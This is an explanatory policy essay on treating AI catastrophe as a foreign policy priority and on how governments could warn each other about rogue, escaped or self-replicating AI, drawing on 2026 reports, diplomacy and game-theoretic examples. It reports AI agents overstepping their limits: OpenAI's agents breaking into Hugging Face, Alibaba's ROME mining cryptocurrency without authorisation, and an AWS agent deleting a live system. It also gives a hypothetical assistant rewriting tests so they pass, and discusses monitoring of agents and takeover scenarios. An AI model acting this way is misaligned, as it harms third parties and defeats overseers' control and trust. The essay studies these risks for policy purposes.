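# AI catastrophe as a foreign policy priority, and how governments could warn each other about rogue AI

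## What a rogue AI is and how it could concern several governments

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its authorised limits without a person directing it to. The term covers both an AI office assistant that forwards a file it had no permission to open and the case that worries researchers most, a very capable system that runs on computers its developer does not own and that nobody can switch off. Most current concern is about AI agents. Unlike traditional software, an agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human intervention, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. It may read email, browse the web or write code, so its errors can have effects well outside a conversation.

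Faulty software is usually a matter for its maker and perhaps a regulator. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, suggested in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security too, since a local failure could spread across national boundaries. The concern behind the diplomacy is catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass deaths or of the lasting failure of systems that societies depend on. Existential risk is narrower, meaning the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. No rogue AI has yet caused harm on a catastrophic scale.

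### Six terms that people mix up

In misuse, a person directs an AI system to do harm. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write ten thousand messages in the style of a bank, and the police can look for the fraudster.

An accident is unintended harm caused by a mistake or a careless setup. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. The agent deleted the live system and rebuilt it, and the service was down for 13 hours.

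Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, a coding assistant told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reprinted a passage in which the UN panel distinguished misalignment from ordinary error. A system that errs through ignorance usually improves as it becomes more competent, but a misaligned system may get worse because better planning helps it pursue the wrong aim.

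Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. For example, a shopkeeper might withdraw an AI agent's permission to reorder stock and see the change confirmed on screen, while a second agent, to which the first had handed part of the job, keeps ordering. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a military version of the same fault, involving supply shipments.

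An AI going rogue and people losing control of it often happen together, but either can happen alone. The Hindustan Times reports that researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. This was rogue behaviour on a small scale, and people can stop such behaviour if they catch it in time. Conversely, people can lose control of an agent even when all its actions stay within the rules. Bollinger and colleagues found that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

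Self-replication is the ability of an AI system to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running without human help. For example, an assistant might rent a server on the company's credit card, install itself there and start work. Many agents are fairly small programs that send their questions over the internet to a large model on someone else's machines. If an agent copies only the small program, the copy still depends on the model's provider, which can cut off its access. Copying the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, removes that dependence, though the copy still needs powerful hardware. An AI that can copy itself is not necessarily rogue, and if a person orders the copying, the case is one of misuse.

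### How much control has to go

The UN panel's working definition of loss of control, given above, sets no minimum level of damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, taken from an international scientific assessment. It requires that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control and that "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". This narrow definition keeps lesser events out of the paper's planning for catastrophes.

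Other definitions of loss of control differ in the causes they include. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists self-replication, deception and resistance to changes in a system's goals among the possible sources of the risk. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the literature, found no agreed definition that a policymaker could act on, and proposed three grades instead. A "deviation" does some harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with extinction as the example.

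In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that nearly all of this work fails to define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. This definition shifts attention from the machine to the people. A court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control over its own work, although no AI system has gained any. On this account, loss of control doesn't require anything like superintelligence and has existed for a long time. Chin and colleagues even count the Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy as a case of goal misalignment, whereas under the UN panel's distinction it would probably be a plain error.

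The number of incidents depends heavily on the definition. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported cases, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, and 10.5 a day at an earlier peak in March, according to the Hindustan Times. Yet in June Bollinger and colleagues, who drew on the same organisation's records, wrote that nobody had confirmed a single real-world incident of the kind they were modelling, and treated the recorded cases as precursors. Depending on the definition, a government that promised to warn its neighbours of every "loss of control" would either send several warnings a day or send none until the most serious kind of incident had happened. The UN panel's wording seems the better starting point for early warning, provided governments add a severity threshold. By the time a case meets the strict definition,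 a warned government may be able to do little about it.

There is also a dispute over who is to blame. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says that it first understood the break-in as a security issue and only later as the work of misaligned models. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think that calling it misalignment excuses the company by presenting a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, an essay in Social Europe, argues that the agents broke out to serve an assigned goal more perfectly, not to rebel, and that whoever set the goal remains responsible. The UN panel is closer to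 these critics than they acknowledge, since it too named neglected cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson. A government can decide whether to warn another without settling this dispute, but it needs to know what the system is doing and whether anyone can stop it.

### Why one country's failure reaches others

Suppose a company in California trains a model, a data centre in Ireland runs it for a company in Brazil, and the Brazilian company's AI agent breaks into a hospital network in Kenya. Kenyan officials can see the damage but have no authority over the machines causing it. Irish officials could order those machines shut down but have no reason to inspect them. The Californian and Brazilian companies hold the records that would explain the agent's behaviour.

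Most governments are in a position similar to Kenya's. The United States holds 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so for other countries a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is nearly always a foreign product. The effects also reach other countries. El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms* reports that experts who met alongside the UN General Assembly in September 2026 counted breaches in Australia's public healthcare system among the summer's AI incidents.

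Borders are even less of a barrier because a model's weights can be copied. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Küsters points out in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* that the defenders used a Chinese open-weight model, alongside American ones, to contain an attack by an American company's agents. Access to a foreign model helped in that case, but if a published model turned out to be dangerous, neither its developer nor the developer's government could recall the copies.

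The victim of a rogue AI could also blame the wrong party. Victims who find an intruder must work out who or what is behind it (security specialists call this attribution), and an agent with no human director can look much like a foreign intelligence service. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine the attacker as a Chinese company's model and wrote, "This would be an international crisis." This was a thought experiment, and he gave no evidence about how officials would react. Still, it suggests that governments could use a prompt warning to tell the other side that nobody ordered the attack.

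### Who finds out first

The developer has the best view of a rogue AI, because it holds the system's logs and can see what its agents are doing inside its own network. But it may not read those logs in time. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim knew of the harm first but did not know the cause. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

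Outside evaluators and AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) can learn of a dangerous ability before the public does, or see it in their own laboratories. According to Eurasia Review, the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during one of its evaluations on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But these bodies can examine only the models they have access to, and most countries have little capacity to test models. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports that existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose.

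When an agent relies on a frontier model, its requests pass through a small number of cloud companies, which can monitor them. Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees had more confidence in monitoring this traffic than in any other way of detecting rogue agents. Bollinger and colleagues consider it close to signals intelligence, the interception work of spy agencies. An intelligence agency might therefore notice a foreign company's runaway agent before the company's own government did, then hesitate to mention it because the warning would reveal what the agency can intercept. Users also catch some cases by posting odd conversations, which independent trackers collect. An agent running entirely on private hardware leaves far less evidence for outsiders to find.

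Bollinger and colleagues found no institution that brings these sources together to watch for loss of control. The UN panel likewise says in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Even a government with excellent regulators and spies may have only part of the evidence about a problem, with the rest in other countries.

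### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title, which people often treat as one, by when they happen, which way the information flows and what they are for.

If a tester discovers that a new model can escape a widely used kind of sealed test environment, telling other laboratories so that they can fix theirs is information sharing. This goes on continuously and in several directions, can happen before anyone is harmed, and depends on trust. If an agent later escapes and breaks into another firm's servers, the formal notice the developer sends to a designated authority is an incident report. It follows a defined event, travels one way, and is usually required by law. Cutting off the agent's passwords and isolating the affected machines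 is incident response, which happens in real time.

Confusing the three causes practical problems. If a remark in a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will share less. A law that compels reports does not give the office that receives them staff who can act on them. The Forum also wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, with near misses left mostly to voluntary sharing. That position calls for some caution because the Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which would have to do the reporting. Its scheme also has no step at which one government tells another, so a company can meet every duty at home while the government of the country where the damage is happening hears nothing.

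### What governments can agree to

The instruments for filling that gap run from cheap words to binding law. In ascending order of commitment they are:

1. A statement sets out what governments want and binds nobody. In September 2026 the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister announced one, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which asked for international standards and mandatory testing before release.
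2. A dialogue commits officials to meet and keep talking, as at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Experts who do not formally represent their governments can hold a looser version, known as a Track II dialogue.
3. An incident channel is a standing line between governments for urgent notice of serious AI incidents, such as the one with China that the United States announced in September 2026. It needs people at both ends who will answer, and some shared idea of what deserves a call.
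4. A sharing arrangement keeps information moving between emergencies, with rules on what each side passes on and how the other may use it. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum have had one since March 2025, limited to flaws in models, threats against them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.
5. A treaty binds states in international law, and can oblige them to give notice, admit inspectors or limit what their companies build.

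Governments can skip steps toward cooperation. For example, two rivals with no prospect of a treaty may still want a telephone line between them, and may want one more than friendly governments do.

This leaves open whether governments should treat catastrophic risk from AI as a foreign policy priority in its own right, regardless of the state of their rivalry. It also leaves open how researchers, companies and governments could share information about misaligned, escaped or self-replicating AI across borders.

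People hold four main positions on the first question. Some want diplomacy on AI catastrophe kept separate from other issues, so that it continues when relations over trade or Taiwan go badly. Others put strategic competition first and want the United States to keep its technical lead and build safety arrangements with allies before approaching China. A third group relies on deterrence, expecting states not to make a reckless bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it. A fourth thinks that only a binding treaty, with limits on development and a way to verify compliance, would be enough.

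## The case for treating AI catastrophe as a foreign policy priority in its own right

Governments usually deal with AI as part of another policy area. They treat chip exports as trade policy, for example, and military drones as defence. Some people think preventing an AI catastrophe should instead be a standing task for diplomats, who would continue it even when relations with a rival were bad. Their argument has three premises.

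One reason is that a catastrophe would harm every country, including the one where it began. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, an article for Foreign Affairs, point out that someone could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack hospital networks from anywhere in the world. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, start from the more basic premise that the United States and China both want the human race to survive. The premise is strong for an engineered pandemic or an AI that nobody can stop, but weaker for smaller disasters. If a runaway system crippled one country's power grid, a hostile government might be pleased. So the argument supports prioritizing the worst outcomes rather than AI accidents in general.

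One state's precautions cannot fully protect it from another's failure. A country can test every model its own companies release and still be harmed by one trained abroad. Knight and Singer cite US government research on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Standard tricks for getting round safety controls drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American ones. These figures concern misuse by people, so they are only indirect evidence about rogue AI, but they show how uneven precautions can be between countries whose models anyone can use. Defences at home still help, since well-maintained software is harder for any intruder to break into, but they can't prevent a pathogen from crossing the border.

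The last premise is that the danger would exist even without a rival. If China had no advanced AI, American companies would still be competing with each other, and OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. Third countries and private groups add to the danger because, as Brundage and Werner note, progress by the two leading countries makes it easier for others to build similar systems.

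A state should address a danger from its own companies through domestic regulation, but other countries can't regulate those companies' laboratories and have to use diplomacy with the government that can.

If all three premises hold, AI catastrophe should remain a priority even if US-China relations improve, because better relations would not remove the danger. Nor would the danger be less urgent if relations worsened. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) lists AI safety with climate change and nuclear security among the problems that no geopolitical bloc can solve alone. The premises also imply that Washington should press friendly governments as well as China to address the risk. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* similarly argues that governance of such a risk cannot be confined to a democratic alliance.

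A government could accept this whole argument and still compete by controlling chip exports and trying to build the best models.

### When holding back pays

Whether a state should also slow its own AI development is a harder question, and it depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. A small example with fictitious numbers shows how.

Two equally capable states each choose to race or to hold back. The winner of the race gains 10 points and the loser loses 10. Each state scores 0 if both hold back, and 0 on average if both race, because each then has an even chance of winning. A catastrophe takes the same number of points from each state, whoever caused it, and wipes out any winnings. Its chance is 1 per cent if both hold back, 10 per cent if one races and 16 per cent if both do. The table gives the average result for one state at three levels of catastrophe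 loss.

| What the states do | Chance of catastrophe | Catastrophe costs 50 | Catastrophe costs 120 | Catastrophe costs 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 1% | −0.5 | −1.2 | −2 |
| This state races, the rival holds back | 10% | +4 | −3 | −11 |
| This state holds back, the rival races | 10% | −14 | −21 | −29 |
| Both race | 16% | −8 | −19.2 | −32 |

For instance, when a catastrophe means losing 120 points, a state that races alone has a 90 per cent chance of winning 10 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 120. On average, it loses 3 points (9 − 12 = −3).

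When a catastrophe counts as a loss of 50, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it +4 instead of −0.5 if the rival holds back, and −8 instead of −14 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and end up with −8, when they could each have had −0.5 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because each state would want to race even if it were certain that the other was holding back, so only an agreement with penalties would help.

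At a cost of 120, each state does best by matching its rival, holding back if the rival holds back and racing if the rival races. Good information about the rival is very valuable here, because two states that could each see the other holding back would have no reason to start racing.

At 200, holding back is the better choice even against a rival that races (−29 versus −32). A state in this position would slow down out of self-interest, even if it expected the other side to cheat.

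Racing against a restrained rival gains a state 9 points and adds nine percentage points of risk, so it stops being worthwhile once a catastrophe would mean losing more than 9 ÷ 0.09 = 100 points. Holding back against a racing rival gives up 9 points and removes only six percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would mean losing more than 9 ÷ 0.06 = 150 points. With these probabilities, a catastrophe must be more than ten times as bad as losing the race before mutual restraint holds, and more than fifteen times as bad before a state should hold back alone.

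The value leaders place on winning matters just as much. If winning were worth 20 and losing were worth -20, both dividing lines would double, and two states that valued a catastrophe at -120 would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and interprets such remarks as placing the maximum value on winning. But it is not certain that anyone can win. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an essay urging the United States to try harder to beat China to advanced AI. Brakel responded in 2024 that a race only makes sense if someone can win it, and that nobody yet knew how to control systems much smarter than people. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a lead would consist of, since one country could have the best model while the other had more robots and factories.

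Real states are not equal, and the same New Indian Express article describes a more general model, from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that allows for this. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. According to the article, that outcome ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, rather than when its chip supply falls. If so, good evidence about the danger would itself be a diplomatic tool, though a model this simple can't show what China or the United States would do.

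States also give up much less through diplomacy than through restraint. Suppose both states race, and a line for urgent warnings lowers the chance of catastrophe from 16 to 15 per cent without helping either to win. Each state gains 0.5, 1.2 or 2 points, depending on the column, and neither has to trust the other's intentions. The case for making AI catastrophe a priority therefore doesn't depend on the case for slowing down.

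However, cooperation that makes racing safer also makes it more tempting. If shared safety methods cut the risk of catastrophe when one state races alone from 10 to 8 per cent, a state that counts a catastrophe as a loss of 120 would do better by racing against a restrained rival (a payoff of −0.4) than by also holding back (−1.2). Emergency warnings seem less likely to create this problem than a general exchange of safety techniques, but they could still do so.

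### What diplomats should do first

Most advocates of treating AI catastrophe as a separate foreign policy priority start from a case like this one, in which rivals cooperate out of self-interest, but they disagree about what the first step should be.

Brundage and Werner call for a "dual-track strategy", in which the United States competes hard for the lead in AI while working with China to prevent catastrophes. They expect China to have very powerful AI sooner or later, because it has the engineers and export controls only delay its access to computing power. They think both countries want everyone to prosper and nobody to be wiped out, but compete over who gains more. Chinese leaders who saw American AI as a threat to their rule might cut corners on safety or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. Brundage and Werner therefore want Washington first to make clear that it does not mean to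 destabilise them, and then to negotiate commitments that each side can check, probably by tracking the use of computing power.

Such reassurance would be hard to believe from a government openly trying to stay ahead. Brundage and Werner do suggest that the United States go beyond words and pay to fix flaws in open-source software that the whole world uses.

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan 2026), an essay republished by the Australian centre Asialink, that the first step should be talks between senior officials. He thinks diplomacy is essential because the competition is so intense. He values unofficial talks between experts but sees no substitute for direct contact between governments, even if it starts modestly. He acknowledges that this is slow work. In November 2024 Biden and Xi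 Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a statement that took more than a year to negotiate.

Knight and Singer would start at a lower level, with technical experts. They want a narrow conversation, "divorced from the ups and downs" of the wider relationship, about how to test AI systems for dangerous abilities but not about what the tests find. For example, the two sides could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that attacks a model's safety controls to expose weaknesses, without revealing which attacks work. They could compare filters that sit outside a model but would not discuss its inner workings, since those details might help a rival build a better model.

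The first official US-Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan admits that they produced no significant results but thinks that meeting at all was an important step. Knight and Singer say the talks failed because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. They propose inviting specialists who are close to government but outside it, and asking a country such as Britain to keep the conversation going when relations worsen. Their diagnosis seems more useful than Sullivan's for planning a meeting, although it also suggests that Beijing did not regard safety and chips as separate subjects.

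In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), backs a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk that would reach beyond the two powers. Under this light framework, states would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. He thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate, and cites the recent UN convention on cybercrime as a sign that states can still reach agreements in a divided world.

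Others suggest more limited first steps. Wong (2026), writing from Hong Kong in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, proposes a joint committee of officials and experts to maintain a list of warning signs, such as power-seeking behaviour, that both countries would check their models for. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) would save time by adding loss of control to the agenda of existing talks, in which American Treasury officials and Chinese economic planners were already discussing financial stability and misuse of AI.

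A government will do none of this unless it counts such risks among its concerns. Alexandra Bell, who heads the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticised the 2025 US National Security Strategy for justifying isolationism while almost entirely ignoring existential risks (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Her criticism covers existential risks in general, not only AI. It suggests that, before any meeting with China, the US needs to include these risks in the strategy that sets its diplomats' priorities.

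### The companies ask for a way to slow down

In the summer of 2026, much of the pressure for international action came from within the companies building AI. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi put the number of signatures at 1,224 by the next day. Another blogger, Willison, put it at 1,324 a few days later. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for people to control the results, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

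The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague", which probably helped to attract signatures. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, signed the letter and thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter understated the danger. The signatories included senior people such as OpenAI's chief scientist, but a count reproduced by thezvi put them at about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI arm. Nearly half of them came from Anthropic.

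Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the signatories' predicament by its standard name, but that name may not fit if the signatories are right about the size of the danger. In the example above, the prisoner's dilemma arises when a catastrophe is fairly mild compared with losing the race. People who fear a much worse catastrophe are in the middle or right-hand column. In the middle column, being able to check on each other would be enough for them to cooperate.

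Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further in his September essay. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with China and other authoritarian states as far as possible. The last step has four levels. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes narrow agreements at the bottom, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a rule that powerful models must pass tests before release. The next level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The top level is a full pause, which Amodei thinks unlikely because nobody could easily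 verify it.

His offer to China has conditions. He would keep export controls on advanced chips and slow American development only as far as the American lead allows, because he thinks a lead gives time for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and welcomed the new incident channel.

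The companies have money at stake. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A shared limit on the pace of development would tend to keep the leader ahead, and chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic has argued in its own policy work that democracies must lead in AI. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter.

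But a slowdown would be expensive for these companies, whose investors expect rapid growth. The companies' interests are a good reason to examine the design of Amodei's plan, particularly the parts that bind his competitors, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, since Sullivan and Greminger, who don't run AI companies, also want governments to act on it.

### Ranking a risk that nobody can measure

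Wars, pandemics and trade disputes already compete for a foreign minister's limited time. One objection to adding AI catastrophe is that nobody can say precisely how likely it is, so an official could justify ranking it anywhere. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, the Korea Times reports, but this is a judgement, not a measurement. Soares describes experts as split between those who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 to 20 per cent and those who put it above 90 per cent. Sullivan, who wants action, notes that some people see AI as a normal technology that will take decades to adopt fully, while others expect superintelligence within a few years.

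In the two-state example, if the true chances of catastrophe were a tenth of those in the table, the two dividing lines would rise to 1,100 and 1,650. A catastrophe would then have to be 110 times as bad as losing the race, instead of ten times, for mutual restraint to hold. Human extinction might well be that bad, but a ruinous cyberattack probably wouldn't be. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that the trade-offs could weigh against particular forms of restraint even while a serious risk remained.

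Supporters of making AI catastrophe a priority can reply that diplomats don't need a precise ranking to start. Governments prepare for nuclear war without knowing its probability. A warning line that costs little is worth having even if the danger is ten times smaller than they believe, and joint work on testing would help narrow the range of estimates. This argument seems right for cheap measures. It doesn't show that AI should take priority over preventing a war, or that a country should give up a large economic advantage based on a guess. Even cheap measures take up senior officials' time, as the year spent on a single statement about nuclear weapons shows.

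### Whether safety can be kept apart from rivalry

The other main objection is that even if the premises are right, governments may not be able to act on them. A priority that is independent of the rivalry in principle may not stay independent once officials have to negotiate with the rival. Some of the evidence comes from Sullivan himself, who found Chinese officials inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. He also points out that the same AI model can help with research and with weapons, which makes it hard to separate safety from advantage.

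Amodei's essay was badly received. Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and to shut China out of global governance. Falcucci wrote in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that it was unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate.

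But Amodei asked China to cooperate on safety in the same essay in which he asked Washington to widen its lead over China. The reaction is good evidence that a rival will resist that combination, but weaker evidence about how it would respond to a narrower offer. The two governments eventually agreed to one such offer, the 2024 nuclear statement, which covered a single danger and left every other dispute as it was.

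Advocates probably can't separate AI catastrophe completely from other disputes, so they would do better to ask for less. A common pace of AI development affects who wins, so governments will always bargain over it along with chips and Taiwan. Warning the other side that an AI system has escaped gives away much less. The two governments could promise to keep answering such warnings during a dispute, and not to suspend the warning line to punish each other.

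## The case for keeping the lead and working with allies first

Some people who think AI could be catastrophic want the United States to protect its technical lead, build safety arrangements with friendly governments, and approach Beijing later from a stronger position. They can accept that a catastrophe would harm every country and still think an agreement with a rival is the wrong place to start.

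### Why a lead might make AI safer

Their main argument is that a lead gives a company time for safety work. Suppose, for illustration, that an American company trains a model with worrying abilities nine months before any Chinese company could. It can spend three months testing and repairing the model and still release it six months ahead. With a lead of only two months, the same precautions would put the company behind, so it would be tempted to skip them. Amodei's conditional offer to slow American development rests on this argument.

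Promises of restraint are also hard to check. In the earlier two-state example, when a catastrophe meant losing 120 points, each state did best by matching its rival, but that requires knowing what the rival is doing. A state that holds back while its rival secretly races gets −21, worse than the −19.2 it would get by racing too. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, point out that arms control worked when the two sides had some understanding of each other's strategic needs and agreed that verification was practical. They doubt that those precedents fit AI.

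Talks also carry risks. Experts who compare notes may give away methods, and a rival may ask for something in return for cooperating on safety. Knight and Singer thought the Chinese delegation at the 2024 Geneva talks cared more about chip controls, which fits the second worry. If Washington relaxed those controls to keep a safety dialogue going, it would shorten the lead that was meant to allow time for safety work.

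Finally, the country that is ahead can set the rules. Zelikow and colleagues suggest that government testers start with voluntary guidance, which would help protect compliant companies from lawsuits and could later become an international technical standard. Foreign companies that wanted American customers would have a reason to comply long before any treaty required it.

### The Hoover proposal

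The allied version of this position goes back to the same essay, which the Hoover Institution at Stanford published in December 2024. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wrote it with three others. They wanted "a coalition of the ready, willing, and able". Members would have to do dangerous work and keep it secret, so willingness alone would not be enough.

The coalition would study the threat of a hostile government or group using the most advanced models and the threat of losing control of a misaligned, highly capable model. The essay gives much more space to enemies than to loss of control.

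Its evaluators would test the products that companies sell and also deliberately train some models to do harm, under strict security, much as vaccine researchers work with live pathogens. They would use the results to design countermeasures and to tell intelligence agencies what signs would suggest that someone else was building such a model. This is the closest the plan comes to a warning system, and it is meant to warn the allies about their adversaries.

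The American and British AI safety institutes would form the core. They had already agreed to work together and had begun testing models from three leading companies before release. Zelikow and colleagues would add other allies on their merits rather than automatically admit the whole Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which was built to intercept communications. Members would pool expertise, research results, energy and money, and some of the work would draw on classified data. The coalition would not regulate companies, and it would have to protect each company's secrets from competitors.

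Two wider groups would surround this core, and China could belong to both.

| Group | Members | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core coalition | The US and UK institutes, then selected allies | Secret tests of the worst dangers, and countermeasures |
| Suppliers' group | Countries that control the supply of AI hardware, and China if it set up a safety institute | Possibly, offering the benefits of AI to states that accept safeguards |
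| Scientific community | Any country, including China | Shared assessments of the evidence |

Zelikow and colleagues doubted that starting with all countries at once would work. They called the record of universal controls on biological and chemical weapons discouraging. They also noted that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, and did so only after the worst of their confrontation had passed.

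### What governments have built since

Governments have built parts of this scheme, though not always as the essay intended. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how both core institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The American institute also took on guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Several institutes continued joint testing, and Britain signed a separate agreement with Canada. Britain, one of the two core members, also held its first AI dialogue with China before the alliance was finished.

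The largest new structure is Pax Silica, a coalition the United States announced in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips and other inputs that AI needs. On 15 November 2026, ten of its participants signed a declaration, republished in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), that makes protecting these supply chains a shared task. One of the five proposed working groups covers AI security and resilience, and it could become a place to exchange warnings. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed, although Zelikow and colleagues list both among the six countries that dominate the hardware supply chain outside China.

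Pax Silica resembles the suppliers' group in the Hoover essay but leaves out China, which had gone some way towards meeting the essay's condition for joining. China presented its own network of AI safety organisations at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

Washington has also been reluctant to share the models themselves. In June 2026, Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that days later the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let selected countries or companies use such models to strengthen their cyber defences. President Macron accepted that the security risks were real but criticised the restrictions. Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* reports that the Canadian prime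 minister, Mark Carney, spoke about depending less on a few AI providers. An alliance built around American models will attract fewer members if Washington can cut them off without notice.

Some of the allies then issued their own text. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. Its signatories promised to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible loss of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The American treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the talks, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون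 يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* does not list their countries among the signatories.

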